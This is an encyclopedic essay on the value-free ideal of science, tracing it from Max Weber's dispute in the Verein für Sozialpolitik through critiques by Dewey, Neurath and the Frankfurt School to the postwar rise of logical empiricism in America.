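# The value-free ideal of science and its critics

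## What the value-free ideal says

The value-free ideal holds that moral, political, social and personal values should not influence how scientists gather evidence or judge hypotheses. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known early statement of it. For some decades after the Second World War it was close to orthodoxy in the philosophy of science, but it no longer is. In *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, the philosopher Kevin Elliott reports that most scholars who work on the topic no longer think it tenable, though he is himself a critic of the ideal.

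Suppose a labour ministry asks a team of toxicologists whether a solvent used in factories causes cancer. One of them grew up near such a factory and worries about the people who breathe the fumes. Another has done paid work for the manufacturer. Under the value-free ideal, they may still care about health or money, but those concerns must not affect what they conclude from the data.

### Four stages and two kinds of value

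Values could affect the toxicologists' work at four stages, a division that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* credits to Weber. First, the ministry chose the problem, picking this solvent perhaps because a union complained. The toxicologists then gather evidence by choosing animals and doses, examining tissue and collecting exposed workers' medical records. Next, they accept or reject the hypothesis that the solvent causes cancer. Finally, other people use the result to decide whether to ban the solvent, order better ventilation or do nothing.

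Hardly anyone objects to values at the two ends of this sequence, the choice of research questions and the use of results. A society that funds research may reasonably ask scientists to study its problems, even if this makes science somewhat less deep in the long run, and a decision to ban a solvent is political on any view. The physicist Percy Bridgman and the chemist Michael Polanyi seem to have thought, more strictly, that in basic research even the choice of questions should depend only on scientific promise. But the dispute over the ideal is about the middle of the sequence, where scientists gather evidence and accept hypotheses.

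Even there, nobody thinks the toxicologists can avoid every kind of value judgment. Suppose they have tumour rates at five doses. A complicated curve passes through all five points, while a much simpler straight line misses each of them slightly. The data do not determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, so the team has to make a judgment about which qualities make a theory good.

Philosophers call such qualities epistemic (or "cognitive") values. The usual lists include accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and explanatory power. Defenders of the ideal admit them because they take these qualities as signs that a theory is true, or at least that it is good knowledge. Hugh Lacey (1997) points out in *The Constitutive Values of Science* that scientists who share a list can still disagree about how to rank the values and how well a given theory does on one of them. For example,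 astronomers could reasonably disagree, without any political motive, about whether Copernican astronomy was fruitful enough to make up for its poor fit with the physics of its day.

The ideal excludes non-epistemic values, which are moral, political, social and personal, such as the health of workers, fairness, the manufacturer's profit or a researcher's career. Many authors call them "contextual" values. The border between epistemic and non-epistemic values is less clear than the lists suggest. Elliott notes in a companion chapter, *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, that nobody has settled whether aesthetic values are epistemic. He also considers Daniel Steel's definition, on which a value is epistemic if it promotes the acquisition of true beliefs. That definition is sharp, but scientists may be unable to apply it to a particular case until they have found out which beliefs are true.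 Some feminist philosophers doubt that the distinction holds at all.

### Two wordings, and a separate claim about what is possible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the value-free ideal as the view that scientists "should strive to minimize the influence of contextual values on scientific reasoning", for example when gathering evidence or assessing theories. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose criticism set off much of the present debate, drew her 2009 formulation of the ideal from mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science. In her formulation, the judgments "internal" to science, by which scientists evaluate and accept results, "are to be as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values".

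The two wordings mostly agree. Both allow for degrees, since people can strive for something, or get as near to it as is humanly possible, without reaching it. The encyclopedia's wording plainly covers the toxicologists' choice of doses, whereas Douglas's centres on the evaluation of results, and it is debatable whether that includes choosing doses. Versions of the ideal also differ over whose values are at issue. If the ministry instructs the team to err on the side of caution, and the team complies without consulting its own feelings, a social value has still entered the reasoning under Douglas's wording. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, however, have treated the ideal as a ban on scientists' personal value judgments, and on that reading the team has done nothing wrong. Elliott discusses many such variations, and an argument that refutes one version of the ideal may not refute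 another.

All of these versions of the ideal are norms, whereas the value-neutrality thesis is the claim that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and assess hypotheses without making non-epistemic value judgments. Someone could accept the thesis and reject the ideal because they think, for example, that toxicologists could ignore workers' health while reading their results but ought not to. Someone could also reject the thesis and accept the ideal, but they would need value-freedom to be attainable to some degree, because an aim that nobody can approach at all is a poor one. It need not be completely attainable, just as experimenters have good reason to keep trying to bring a sample to thermal equilibrium even though they never quite get there.

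### Lacey's three parts and Reichenbach's two contexts

"Value-free science" can mean more than the ideal, and Lacey defined three components of it in the conclusion of a 1999 book. Impartiality means that scientists accept a theory if and only if it shows the epistemic values to a high degree in relation to the right data, by the most rigorous standards available. Neutrality means that people with any viable set of values can apply some accepted theories to further those values. Autonomy means that only the data, the epistemic values and the researchers' ingenuity should direct how science is run.

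The solvent study shows how autonomy, impartiality and neutrality differ. The ministry commissioned it, so it was never autonomous. It may still be impartial, because who asked the question need not affect how the team answers it. Neutrality is harder to judge from a single study. If toxicologists spent many years learning how to use solvents safely, and nobody studied how to clean metal without them, each result might be impartial, but the results as a whole would still serve the factories better than the people who want the solvents gone. Other writers use "neutrality" in a weaker sense, to mean only that scientific theories contain no statements about what ought to be. A report of tumour rates can be neutral in that sense and one-sided in Lacey's. Of the three, impartiality is closest to the value-free ideal, and a person can defend it while giving up the other two.

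Defenders of the ideal have also drawn on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observed that a mathematician may find a theorem through vague reasoning full of gaps, but then presents it to the public as a series of logical steps. Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and held that the theory of knowledge deals only with justification. On the standard reading, this allows values to play a role in discovery but not in justification. If the toxicologist first suspected the solvent because her neighbours fell ill, that is part of discovery, and it has no bearing on whether the tumour data support her suspicion.

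Alan Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society* shows that Reichenbach himself drew the line for a different reason, to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology, which studies how people actually think. Nor did he think science could be rid of the will. He held that some choices in science lead to permanently divergent systems of knowledge, and his first example was the choice of what science is for.

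The distinction between discovery and justification has several versions, and a person can accept one while rejecting another. In a dissertation on the subject, Aufrecht (2010) argues that Thomas Kuhn, whom many people remember as rejecting the distinction outright, accepted the split between thought processes and justification but rejected the one between values and logic. So a person can agree, as nearly everyone does, that the origin of a hypothesis is irrelevant to its support, and still think that values have a part in deciding how much support is enough. Defenders of the value-free ideal therefore need a separate argument for keeping values out of that decision.

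### Why people want it

One such argument comes from empiricism, the doctrine that knowledge of the world rests on observation. The toxicologists can find out by experiment how many rats developed tumours, but not how many jobs a prevented death is worth. If science produces empirical knowledge, and people cannot settle disagreements about values empirically, then values seem not to belong in science. Several critics of the ideal reject the second premise. They think experience can count for or against a value judgment, as it can for or against a factual one.

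The simpler point that wanting something to be true does not make it true probably persuades more people. The manufacturer's former consultant may badly want the solvent to be safe, but that does not make it any safer. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt uses the term "preference bias" for the corresponding fault in research, in which researchers break the conventional standards of their field to reach a particular result. Tobacco companies, food manufacturers and drug firms have supplied examples. The ideal forbids this bias, including in the toxicologist with the sick neighbours, whose wishes are kinder but are no better as evidence. The ideal's opponents mostly agree on this point, and some think the main purpose of a rule about values in science is to prevent wishful thinking.

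Another argument for the ideal concerns the public's use of science. A trade unionist and a factory owner want different things from the ministry that regulates a solvent, but both need to know what the solvent does. If toxicologists let their own politics influence the answer, one side has reason to distrust it and the other gains an ally instead of an adviser. Relying on experts is also a problem for democratic government, because voters did not choose them. According to Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, the ideal is meant to remove this conflict, because experts do not intrude on democratic politics as long as controversial values play no part in their work. Hicks thinks that this solution defeats itself. On this account, scientists and policymakers in risk assessment have kept up a façade of value-freedom by pretending that they can leave all thought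 of consequences to the political side. Still, the worry about trust is real. When climate scientists' emails were leaked in 2009, readers suspected a political agenda, and that suspicion alone damaged the scientists' authority, although later inquiries cleared them of misconduct.

The historian Robert Proctor found that people have promoted value-freedom to protect science from states, churches and private interests. According to Elliott's summary, he also found a less respectable motive, which was to hide the social side of scientific practice.

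Two twentieth-century episodes are the standard warnings. In the Soviet Union the agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that plants could inherit the effects of treatments such as chilling the seed. He promised a hungry country quick gains in yield, and Stalin backed him. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, recount what followed. In 1939 Lysenko and an ally complained in writing about the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov. The authorities arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. In August 1948 an agricultural congress denounced genetics as a false science. Stalin had personally reviewed Lysenko's speech for the congress. Geneticists could not return to normal teaching and research until after 1964.

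In Germany two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led a movement for "Deutsche Physik" (German physics), which dismissed relativity as Jewish. They won posts and influence for a time but never the Nazi regime's full support, and German physicists working on nuclear energy kept using relativity and quantum mechanics.

These cases show why some barrier between politics and evidence is needed, but they give weaker support for one as strict as the value-free ideal. Lysenko disdained statistics and reported successes that proper trials did not confirm, and the police silenced many of his opponents. His conduct just as clearly violates a more modest rule, that nobody may substitute a value for evidence, and most critics of the ideal accept a rule of that sort.

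### What a refutation has to show

The quickest objection to the ideal, that scientists' values get into their work whatever they intend, is hard to deny as a description but does not refute the ideal. A norm does not become false when people break it, just as common lying does not disprove the duty to be honest. Elliott, who rejects the ideal, similarly argues that case studies showing that values influence scientific reasoning do not yet show that this influence is acceptable. A defender can accept every case and conclude that scientists should try harder. Jacob Stegenga takes roughly this position in *Bias in science can and must be exposed*. He grants that science is full of uncertainty and controversy, and argues that scientists can use its methods to remove their prejudices bit by bit.

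A critic therefore has to do more. She can attack the value-neutrality thesis by showing that the toxicologists could not finish their work without a non-epistemic value judgment. Or she can argue that they should make such judgments even where they could avoid them. Because their evidence will never be conclusive, they risk error whichever way they decide, which philosophers call inductive risk. Workers die if they wrongly clear the solvent, while a firm loses money if they wrongly condemn it. Perhaps toxicologists have a duty to consider that difference.

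Showing that a fully value-free science is unattainable or undesirable may not be enough to defeat the ideal. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean Science*, grant both claims for the sake of argument and still defend the ideal, in the form "scientists should act as if science should be value-free". They argue that trying to be value-free can be worthwhile even if achieving it is not. To answer them, a critic has to show that the effort itself does harm, for instance because toxicologists who believe they have kept values out stop looking for the ones that remain. The ideal may also allow exceptions, as most practical rules do. If so, one study in which the team did better by thinking about the workers' health will not refute it, and the critic needs a reason to expect the same result across much of science.

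## The German value-judgment dispute and Max Weber's demand

Max Weber's demand for value-freedom came out of a quarrel among German economists, most of whom agreed that the state should do more for workers. In 1872 a group of them met at Eisenach to discuss the "social question", the poverty and unrest brought by factory industry. The meeting led to the Verein für Sozialpolitik (Association for Social Policy). Its founders, among them Gustav Schmoller, Lujo Brentano and Adolph Wagner, wanted a course between socialism and laissez-faire, and a liberal journalist mocked them as "socialists of the chair", meaning the professor's chair. The Verein commissioned and published surveys of social conditions and debated how governments should respond.

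Schmoller also led the younger historical school of economics. Its members distrusted general laws deduced from self-interest, and studied how the economies of particular nations had grown together with their laws, customs and moral ideas. Weber, himself a member of the Verein, thought it a confusion to suppose that economists who had studied the growth of these moral ideas were therefore well placed to say which reforms a nation needed. Earlier economists had identified what is right with unchanging natural laws, or with whatever economic evolution was bound to bring. The historical school, as he described it in 1904, combined a belief in moral evolution with a sense that values change from age to age, and hoped to turn economics into an "ethical science" with an empirical foundation.

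Weber himself had not always kept facts and value judgments apart. In an 1892 report for the Verein on farm workers east of the Elbe, he declined to say what should happen next, because the questionnaires could not settle that. Even so, according to *Max Weber and the origins of the idea of value-free social science* (1974), he analysed the situation mainly by its importance for the state and the nation. His inaugural lecture at Freiburg in 1895 openly made the German nation's interests the standard for economic policy. In 1913 he wrote that on many important points he could no longer identify with that lecture.

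Weber thought the matter had become urgent because professors kept making value judgments in their lectures after they had stopped agreeing on values. Forty years earlier, he wrote in 1917, economists widely believed that only one practical standpoint was ultimately correct, and it rested on a fairly simple idea of justice. Professors now appealed instead to various cultural values or to the teacher's "personality".

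### From a journal's programme to a closed meeting

In 1904 Weber, Werner Sombart and Edgar Jaffé took over the *Archiv für Sozialwissenschaft und Sozialpolitik*, a journal that published both research on social conditions and criticism of legislation. In a programmatic essay, *Die "Objektivität" sozialwissenschaftlicher und sozialpolitischer Erkenntnis* (1904), known in English as *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, Weber explained how a scientific journal could do both. All three editors endorsed its call for a strict separation of empirical knowledge from value judgments.

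The dispute soon became tied to academic freedom. In 1908 university teachers met at Jena to vote on a resolution on the subject. *Lehrfreiheit, Lernfreiheit, Wertfreiheit* (Josephson 2004) recounts that the resolution's supporters warned of Catholic parties in Germany and Austria that wanted to restrict what professors could teach. Weber was also thinking of the sociologist Robert Michels, whom German universities had kept out because he was a Social Democrat. Josephson argues that Weber's campaign for value-freedom makes sense only in this context. The two issues are connected because a government that expects professors to teach political convictions has a reason to check those convictions before it appoints anyone.

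The dispute came into the open at the Verein's general assembly in Vienna in September 1909. The published proceedings, *Verhandlungen des Vereins für Socialpolitik in Wien, 1909*, list a memorial to a deceased member, the businesses run by towns, and the productivity of the national economy as the agenda. Weber and Sombart attacked the last of these on 29 September. Judging whether a national economy has become more productive can require a value judgment as well as measurement. Suppose that farmers switch from grain to wine for export, so that the market value of the harvest rises while bread becomes more expensive for the poor. An economist can report both changes, but to say that the economy has become more productive, he has to decide how much weight to give to the people who buy the bread. Market prices do not settle this, because they reflect what people are able to pay.

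The Verein's committee then asked members for written statements and printed them in 1913 for private use. Weber sent one, as did Otto Neurath, later a leading member of the Vienna Circle, and the Viennese sociologist Rudolf Goldscheid, who took the other side from Weber. The committee discussed the statements behind closed doors in January 1914, and Weber and Sombart were in the minority. Weber published a revised version of his statement in 1917, which Edward Shils and Henry Finch translated as *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* in Weber's *The Methodology of the Social Sciences* (1949). In his foreword to that book, Shils points out that by 1917 patriotic professors were using the authority of their disciplines to support their politics in the war.

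### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Weber used "value judgment" to mean a practical judgment that something people can influence is satisfactory or unsatisfactory. His argument starts from pairs of questions that look alike. Evidence about the course of events can answer how a situation will probably develop, or what attitude people will probably take to a problem. Asking whether anyone should try to push the situation in that direction, or whether that attitude is right, is asking for a norm. Weber held that the validity of a norm is entirely different in kind from the truth of an empirical statement.

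Facts alone never establish what anyone should do. "Shorter shifts reduce accidents" does not imply "the state ought to shorten shifts" unless someone adds that fewer accidents are worth the cost of shorter shifts. Johannes Weiß notes in his introduction to Weber's *Verstehende Soziologie und Werturteilsfreiheit* (2018), a volume of the collected works, that value judgments do not establish facts either. Even a deep conviction that workers deserve more rest is not evidence that rest reduces accidents.

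Weber argued that even a clear historical trend does not settle what a person should do. His example was the syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist who puts his hopes in strikes. A social scientist might prove to him that his strikes will fail and provoke a reaction that leaves the workers worse off. This gives him reason to stop if he strikes in order to succeed, but not if he strikes to stay true to his convictions whatever the result. In the second case, Weber thought it a logical error to criticise him for being ineffective.

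Weber's logical point was that observation alone cannot establish value judgments. He rejected the argument that this follows from people's disagreement about values. People disagree about facts too, he observed, and they might agree more readily on whether somebody is a scoundrel than specialists do on how to read a damaged inscription. He did believe that ultimate values are in a conflict that no science can resolve, and compared it to the struggle between God and the Devil, but he described the logical point as independent of his theory of values. Someone who thinks there are moral truths can therefore accept the logical point, as long as she does not expect to establish those truths by observation alone.

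The value-free ideal as philosophers now discuss it goes beyond the logical gap between facts and values. Nobody can deduce a fact from a value, but that leaves open whether values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands for a factual claim. In 1904 Weber came nearest to the modern ideal in a remark about bias. He admitted that scholars' outlooks constantly influence their arguments, so that even on plain questions of cause and effect they weigh an argument differently when the result would help their ideals. The editors of the *Archiv* did not claim to be exempt. Weber treated this bias as a human weakness, but he still held scholars to the standard that a correct proof in the social sciences should also convince a Chinese reader, even one to whom European ethical demands meant nothing.

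### What an economist can tell a reformer

Weber wanted science to inform policy. If a minister in 1904 wants to cap the factory day at ten hours to protect workers' health, an economist can investigate whether the cap would do that or whether workers would simply take second jobs. If the cap could not work under existing conditions, the economist may say that the aim itself is pointless in practice. He can also estimate how much the cap would harm other things the minister values, such as weekly earnings or the survival of small workshops. Weber thought this was one of the most important services of a science, because almost every aim requires some sacrifice and people prefer not to look at it.

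Science can also check the aim for consistency. Suppose the minister defends the cap by arguing that workers are too poor to bargain as equals with employers. That principle applies at least as strongly to women sewing at home, whom his bill leaves out. The economist can show him that he must extend the bill, find another principle or live with the contradiction. Weber wrote that people are often mistaken about their own values. The discussion may also reveal that the minister's plan would violate a value he had never considered.

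The choice then belongs to the minister. Science cannot determine how much lost pay an improvement in health is worth, or how far a good aim excuses bad side effects. An economist cannot avoid these value judgments by recommending a compromise. Weber wrote in 1904 that a compromise between the parties is no more scientifically true than the programme of either extreme. Advice about means is purely empirical only when the end is completely definite, which it seldom is. Weber gives the example of people who all agree to enlarge the army and make the wealthy pay for it. Once they discuss how, he says, it generally turns out that each had understood the purpose differently.

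Weber let contributors to the *Archiv* express their ideals on two conditions. They had to make clear to readers and to themselves which standards they were judging by, and they had to show, in his words, "where the thinking researcher stops and the willing person begins to speak". Under those conditions, he thought, an author who states his own ideals while criticising a bill may even help readers, because the contrast brings out the legislator's ideals. He saw no connection between lacking convictions and being objective. In the 1917 essay he allowed writers to put a fact and an evaluation in the same sentence if they did not mislead readers about which was which. He was much harder on lecturers who claimed to let "the facts speak for themselves" while selecting them to support their own politics.

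### The lecture hall and the anarchist

Weber opened the 1917 essay by separating his logical thesis from the question of whether professors should announce their value judgments when they teach. He wrote that this question is itself one of value, which science cannot settle, because the answer depends on what a person thinks universities are for. A professor who wants to form his students' characters may accept the thesis and still preach, so long as he tells his students relentlessly which statements are facts and which are evaluations. Weber found passionate preachers like the historian Heinrich von Treitschke the most tolerable, because their emotion let the audience discount what they said. He thought facts and exhortations delivered in the same cool tone were more dangerous to students.

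Weber's own policy was that professors should keep their politics out of the lecture hall. He argued that students need certain courses to get on in their careers and cannot answer back, and that the state protects professors from outside control because of their specialist competence, which does not extend to prophecy. A professor can speak as a citizen in newspapers and at public meetings, where others can contradict him. Weber also had a reason specific to the German Empire, where nobody could freely discuss whether the monarch's position was compatible with the nation's interests abroad. He thought it more dignified for scholars to avoid questions of value altogether than to discuss only the permitted ones.

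Weber argued that if professors may promote their political views in their teaching, every party must be represented among them, but Schmoller wanted to keep Marxists and "Manchesterites" (free-traders) out of university posts. A leading jurist would have admitted socialists, but not an anarchist as a teacher of law, since anarchists deny the validity of law altogether. Weber held that an anarchist could be a good legal scholar. Because he does not share the conventions that others find self-evident, he may notice problems in the basic assumptions of legal theory that they overlook. A jurist does not have to prove that law is worth having, just as a physician does not have to prove that prolonging life is always desirable. With this example, Weber separates competence from conviction and gives universities a reason to appoint people with unpopular views, but he also concedes that a scholar's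 values can affect which problems he sees.

### Value-relevance

Weber thought that cultural values guide what historians and economists choose to study. He called this "value-relevance" (*Wertbeziehung*), a term he took from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert. Social reality is endlessly detailed, so scholars who want to understand particular events in it need some way to decide what deserves attention. Weber argued in 1904 that an event counts as "socio-economic" only because of the interest people take in it. Dealings on the stock exchange interest economists directly. Religious life interests them only where it has economic effects, and the artistic taste of a period only where economic conditions have helped to shape it.

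Weber held, however, that once a scholar has her question, values should play no further part in answering it. In his example, people study Gothic cathedrals because they find them beautiful, and no empirical method can establish that they are. But a historian can discover, without judging their beauty, that the style arose largely from a technical solution to the problem of supporting cross-arched vaults. Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, gives the more modern example of research on poverty and social mobility. These topics matter from several political points of view, and the values behind a study of them define what is at issue without favouring any party's position on it.

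Weber knew that vocabulary was the weak spot in this scheme. "Adaptation" sounds like a biological term, but economists used it to recommend whatever was succeeding. He wrote that, by any empirical meaning of the word, the few Indians who lived around Salt Lake before the Mormons came were as well or as badly adapted as the populous settlements that followed. Science cannot correct a person who admires what the Mormons built or one who prefers the desert. He treated "progress" in the same way and accepted it only in a technical sense, for better means to a fixed end. This works well for building vaults, but it is much less clear whether social scientists can remove the evaluation from every concept they need, and later critics have built a separate argument on that doubt.

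### Positions that Weber did not hold

Several common objections to Weber apply only to views he rejected. He took science's commitment to truth for granted, so he did not think science free of all values. He complained in 1917 that people still objected "in all seriousness" that science pursues valuable results and that scholars evaluate when they choose a subject, as if he had overlooked this. He also accepted that social scientists may study values, and pointed out that sociology and marginal utility theory do little else. He called the charge of relativism probably the crudest misunderstanding of all, because a person who thinks that one must choose between God and the Devil does not think both choices equally good.

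Hammersley also objects to calling Weber a positivist. Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, thought social science could resolve questions of value by distinguishing healthy from sick societies, an idea Émile Durkheim later took up. Weber denied that any science could resolve such questions. Some of the confusion comes from translation. The German title of the 1917 essay speaks of *Wertfreiheit*, "value-freedom", and the 1974 article on its origins calls Shils and Finch's phrase "ethical neutrality" at most a questionable interpretation.

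Weber also wrote that the separation is difficult and that everyone who attempts it fails at times. He compared it to the moral law, which people regard as binding even though nobody can completely fulfil it. Menon and Stegenga's case for striving towards an unattainable value-freedom thus has a precedent in Weber.

### Schmoller, Goldscheid and the Frankfurt School

Schmoller's defence was more careful than Weber's polemics suggest, since he did not treat every professor's opinion as science. He distinguished the value judgments of parties and classes from those that whole peoples come to share, and thought that agreement on the latter was growing. He had a point about much everyday reform. Weber himself listed emergency credit, factory inspection and poor relief among the matters on which people appear to agree about the aim and argue only about the means. Weber replied that this agreement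 dissolves as soon as discussion moves to larger questions of economic policy, and that science exists to question what convention treats as self-evident. The reply is sound, since wide acceptance does not make a norm valid. It shows that an economist cannot present moral standards as findings of economics, but it does not refute Schmoller's deeper belief that objective moral standards exist.

Goldscheid thought that values guide social research whether scholars admit it or not, and that scholars should therefore state their aims openly and work them out systematically. He wanted a "human economy" (*Menschenökonomie*), which would treat people as a kind of capital and count exhaustion, illness and early death as losses. According to his collected works, Weber took part in a discussion of this idea at a philosophy congress in Heidelberg in 1908, and in 1917 he called the term fundamentally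 confused. This was too severe, because Goldscheid could have cast much of his programme as the kind of study Weber approved of, for instance by calculating how much sickness and how many lost years of work long shifts cause. But no such calculation shows that an economy ought to develop human capacities as far as possible, and on that point Weber's objection holds.

Frankfurt School thinkers, who drew on Marx, made a more political charge. At a 1964 congress in Heidelberg marking the centenary of Weber's birth, Herbert Marcuse argued that Weber's conception of reason covers only efficient means. He said that a science that takes its ends from outside will serve whoever has the power to set them. Max Horkheimer recalled his disappointment at the scrupulous neutrality of a lecture Weber gave after the First World War, when students were hoping for guidance about the revolution. Jürgen Habermas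 objected that if science can rank means but reason cannot judge ends, politics comes down to arbitrary decisions. The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner had similarly complained in 1962 that value-freedom had become an excuse for selling one's skills to the highest bidder.

Weber would not have seen himself as an obedient expert. He wrote with contempt of professors who posed as neutral while speaking for powerful interests, and noted that they were promoted faster. Yet his rule about findings does not help researchers choose an employer, and value-relevance leaves the choice of subjects to whatever interests prevail. If those with money and power choose the questions, the research as a whole can lack neutrality in Lacey's sense, even if each answer is impartial. This limits what the rule can achieve, but it is no reason to let politics decide the answers.

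Habermas's objection applies to Weber's belief that reason cannot settle conflicts between ultimate values. Hammersley thinks Weber was wrong about this, unless "reason" means only strict deduction from premises beyond doubt, because people do give better and worse reasons for their priorities. But the demand to separate findings from evaluations does not depend on Weber's belief. If people can reason about ends, a minister has even more reason to know which part of an economist's advice is evidence and which part is an argument about ends that he may dispute.

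## How value-free philosophy of science became standard after 1945

Otto Neurath, who had sent the Verein a statement on value judgments in 1913, worked after the First World War as an economic planner for the short-lived Bavarian Republic. He then became a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who founded logical empiricism with allies in Berlin such as Reichenbach. Logical empiricists held that all factual knowledge rests on observation, and that philosophers should use modern logic to clarify what scientists' statements mean. Several were politically active. Neurath and the physicist Philipp Frank wanted their philosophy to help bring about social reform. Rudolf Carnap, who worked mainly on logic, recalled in an autobiography published in 1963 that he and most other members of the Circle had been socialists.

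Many logical empiricists, though not Neurath, moved to the United States in the 1930s. Logical empiricism had been a fairly minor movement in the German-speaking world, but it flourished in America. Verhaegh (2025), in *American Philosophy and the Intellectual Migration*, counts 178 exiled philosophers, broadly defined, and finds that by 1953 eight of the eleven most prestigious American philosophy departments had émigrés on their staff. Yet the philosophers of science who followed the logical empiricists wrote about explanation, probability and the structure of theories, and very little about politics. Most also took for granted that science should be value-free.

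Historians have mostly tried to explain why philosophers of science withdrew from social questions. But a philosopher can stay out of politics without accepting the value-free ideal, or campaign for socialism and still insist that politics should not affect how anyone reads the data. The withdrawal explains the ideal's success only indirectly, because a norm can go unchallenged for a long time when few people study the cases that might count against it.

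### What the logical empiricists held about values

Most logical empiricists thought that value statements were neither true nor false, a view called non-cognitivism. In *Philosophy and Logical Syntax* (1935), Carnap argued that "killing is evil" is really the command "do not kill" phrased as a factual statement. People can obey or reject a command, but no observation could confirm it.

Like Weber, non-cognitivists hold that a scientist cannot discover what people ought to do, but their view is compatible with science having political aims. Someone who thinks "reduce poverty" is a command can still issue it and organise a research institute to carry it out. Nor does non-cognitivism imply the value-free ideal. The ideal is a rule for how scientists should behave, so on Carnap's account it would also be a command, neither true nor false, and its supporters would have to persuade people to adopt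 it. They might say that values are mere preferences, and that a conclusion influenced by preferences is arbitrary. This is a good reason to follow the evidence where it settles the matter, but Neurath thought the evidence often does not settle it.

Brown (2024), in *Four Traditions in the History of Values in Science (1867-2000)*, describes Neurath as a kind of non-cognitivist who still gave science social aims. Neurath avoided the word "values", which sounded metaphysical to him, and spoke of "auxiliary motives". He held that when evidence leaves several theories open and people have to act, they should choose the theory that best serves their practical purposes. On this view, if two forecasts of a city's population fit the records equally well, a council deciding how many flats to build should choose the forecast that best serves its purposes. Neurath used the term "pseudo-rationalism"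 for the belief that a value-free social science could tell people which purposes to have. Weber would have agreed that it could not. But a follower of Weber could object to Neurath's view of theory choice, because the council may build for the higher forecast without anyone accepting it as true.

Carnap, unlike Neurath, separated philosophy from advocacy. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934) he proposed to replace traditional philosophy with the "logic of science", the study of the formal languages in which scientists could state their theories. For example, a psychologist may choose a language in which every psychological term reduces to terms of physics. Carnap thought no argument could prove this language correct, and that the choice depends on what people want to do with it. He favoured it himself, partly because it would leave no room for notions such as the *Volksgeist*, the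 supposed spirit of a people, which nationalists liked. But Edgar (2007) points out in *Logical Empiricism, Politics, and Professionalism* that Carnap did not count this advocacy as philosophy. The philosopher's job was only to say which language would serve which aim, much as Weber's economist tells a minister what a shorter working day would cost. According to Carnap's autobiography, Neurath complained that such neutrality gave comfort to the enemies of social progress.

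### The Unity of Science movement and Dewey's dissent

Neurath's main project in the 1930s was the Unity of Science movement, which held international congresses and began publishing the *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science* in Chicago in 1938. He wanted the sciences to share a language so that people could use them together. A plan to reduce tuberculosis in a city, for example, draws on bacteriology, housing statistics and economics, and the planners need to combine findings from all three. The movement also stood for internationalism and social progress, and it tried to reach the general public.

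The American journal *Philosophy of Science*, which the Marxist chemist William Malisoff founded in 1934, had a similar spirit. Malisoff wanted scientists, philosophers and interested lay people to read it, and advised contributors to leave out formal proofs. Its early volumes included articles on Soviet science and on the social responsibility of scientists.

The American pragmatist John Dewey wrote two pieces for Neurath's encyclopedia, and in the second, *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he rejected the view that value statements merely express feelings or commands. Dewey thought that people judge an end partly by what it takes to reach it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork, in which villagers first taste it after a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get more of it. They really do like pork, but anyone who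 considers the lost houses will see that they have valued it badly. Dewey concluded that value judgments are open to empirical inquiry, because evidence about means and consequences can correct what people value.

Weber could have accepted much of Dewey's argument, but he would have added that a villager who knows that roasting the pork burns down a house, and still prefers the pork, has made no empirical mistake. Dewey denied that any end is beyond revision by further inquiry into what it leads to. His argument makes it hard to treat values as preferences that evidence cannot affect, but it does not derive a value from observation alone, since it works only if the villagers' neighbours care about houses. If Dewey is right, one common reason for keeping values out of science, that nobody can reason about them, is much weaker. But few of the philosophers who built the discipline after the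 war took up his argument.

### Reisch's explanation: the Cold War

In *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science* (2005), the historian George Reisch gives the best-known explanation of the change. He argues that logical empiricism arrived in America as a politically engaged movement and lost its politics in the 1950s under the pressure of anti-communism. Universities made professors sign loyalty oaths as a condition of appointment. Colleagues accused leading logical empiricists of communist sympathies, and the FBI investigated some of them.

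Between 1939 and Neurath's death in 1945, the American philosopher Horace Kallen repeatedly attacked unified science as politically dangerous. He said that "unity" was a watchword of totalitarian states and that calls for it could serve to silence dissenters. The charge was unfair to a movement that counted pluralism among its ideals, but it was damaging. Frank took over the movement after Neurath's death and led an Institute for the Unity of Science, which lost its Rockefeller Foundation funding in 1955. On Reisch's account, the political wing of the movement withered and the technical wing remained, though he does not claim that Carnap and Reichenbach changed their philosophy to please anyone.

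These episodes explain fairly well why Neurath's programme failed in America, but they do not explain why an anti-communist political philosophy of science failed to replace it, which is Edgar's main objection. Kallen and his fellow anti-communist Sidney Hook, both former socialists, thought that philosophers who studied science should defend individual freedom rather than stay neutral. Cold War America rewarded this opinion, and Hook eventually received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. If political pressure had been the whole cause, one would expect a philosophy of science like Hook's to have done well. The neutral wing might have won simply because it was already dominant in the 1940s, but as Edgar says, this dominance also needs explaining.

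The dates also count against a purely political explanation. Katzav and Vaesen (2022), in *The rise of logical empiricist philosophy of science*, accept that anti-communism may have played a part, but note that *The Journal of Philosophy* kept publishing a good deal of pragmatist and other non-analytic work until the end of the 1950s, after the worst of the McCarthy years.

### Professional method, institutions and grants

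Edgar himself suggests that philosophy of science became more professional. Professionals can still be political, as doctors' associations are when they lobby governments, but professions define their work by a body of abstract method. After the war, American philosophers increasingly defined theirs as the logical analysis of concepts. Edgar's evidence comes from the books that trained students. In a 1949 textbook, Arthur Pap conceded that such analysis could affect society only indirectly, by curing people of confused thinking. In a 1943 essay, Herbert Feigl, a former member of the Vienna Circle, had already reduced the tradition Neurath represented to two modest questions, "What do you mean?" and "How do you know?" He reprinted the essay in 1949 to open an anthology for students. If philosophy is only analysis, it excludes Hook's liberalism as well as Neurath's socialism.

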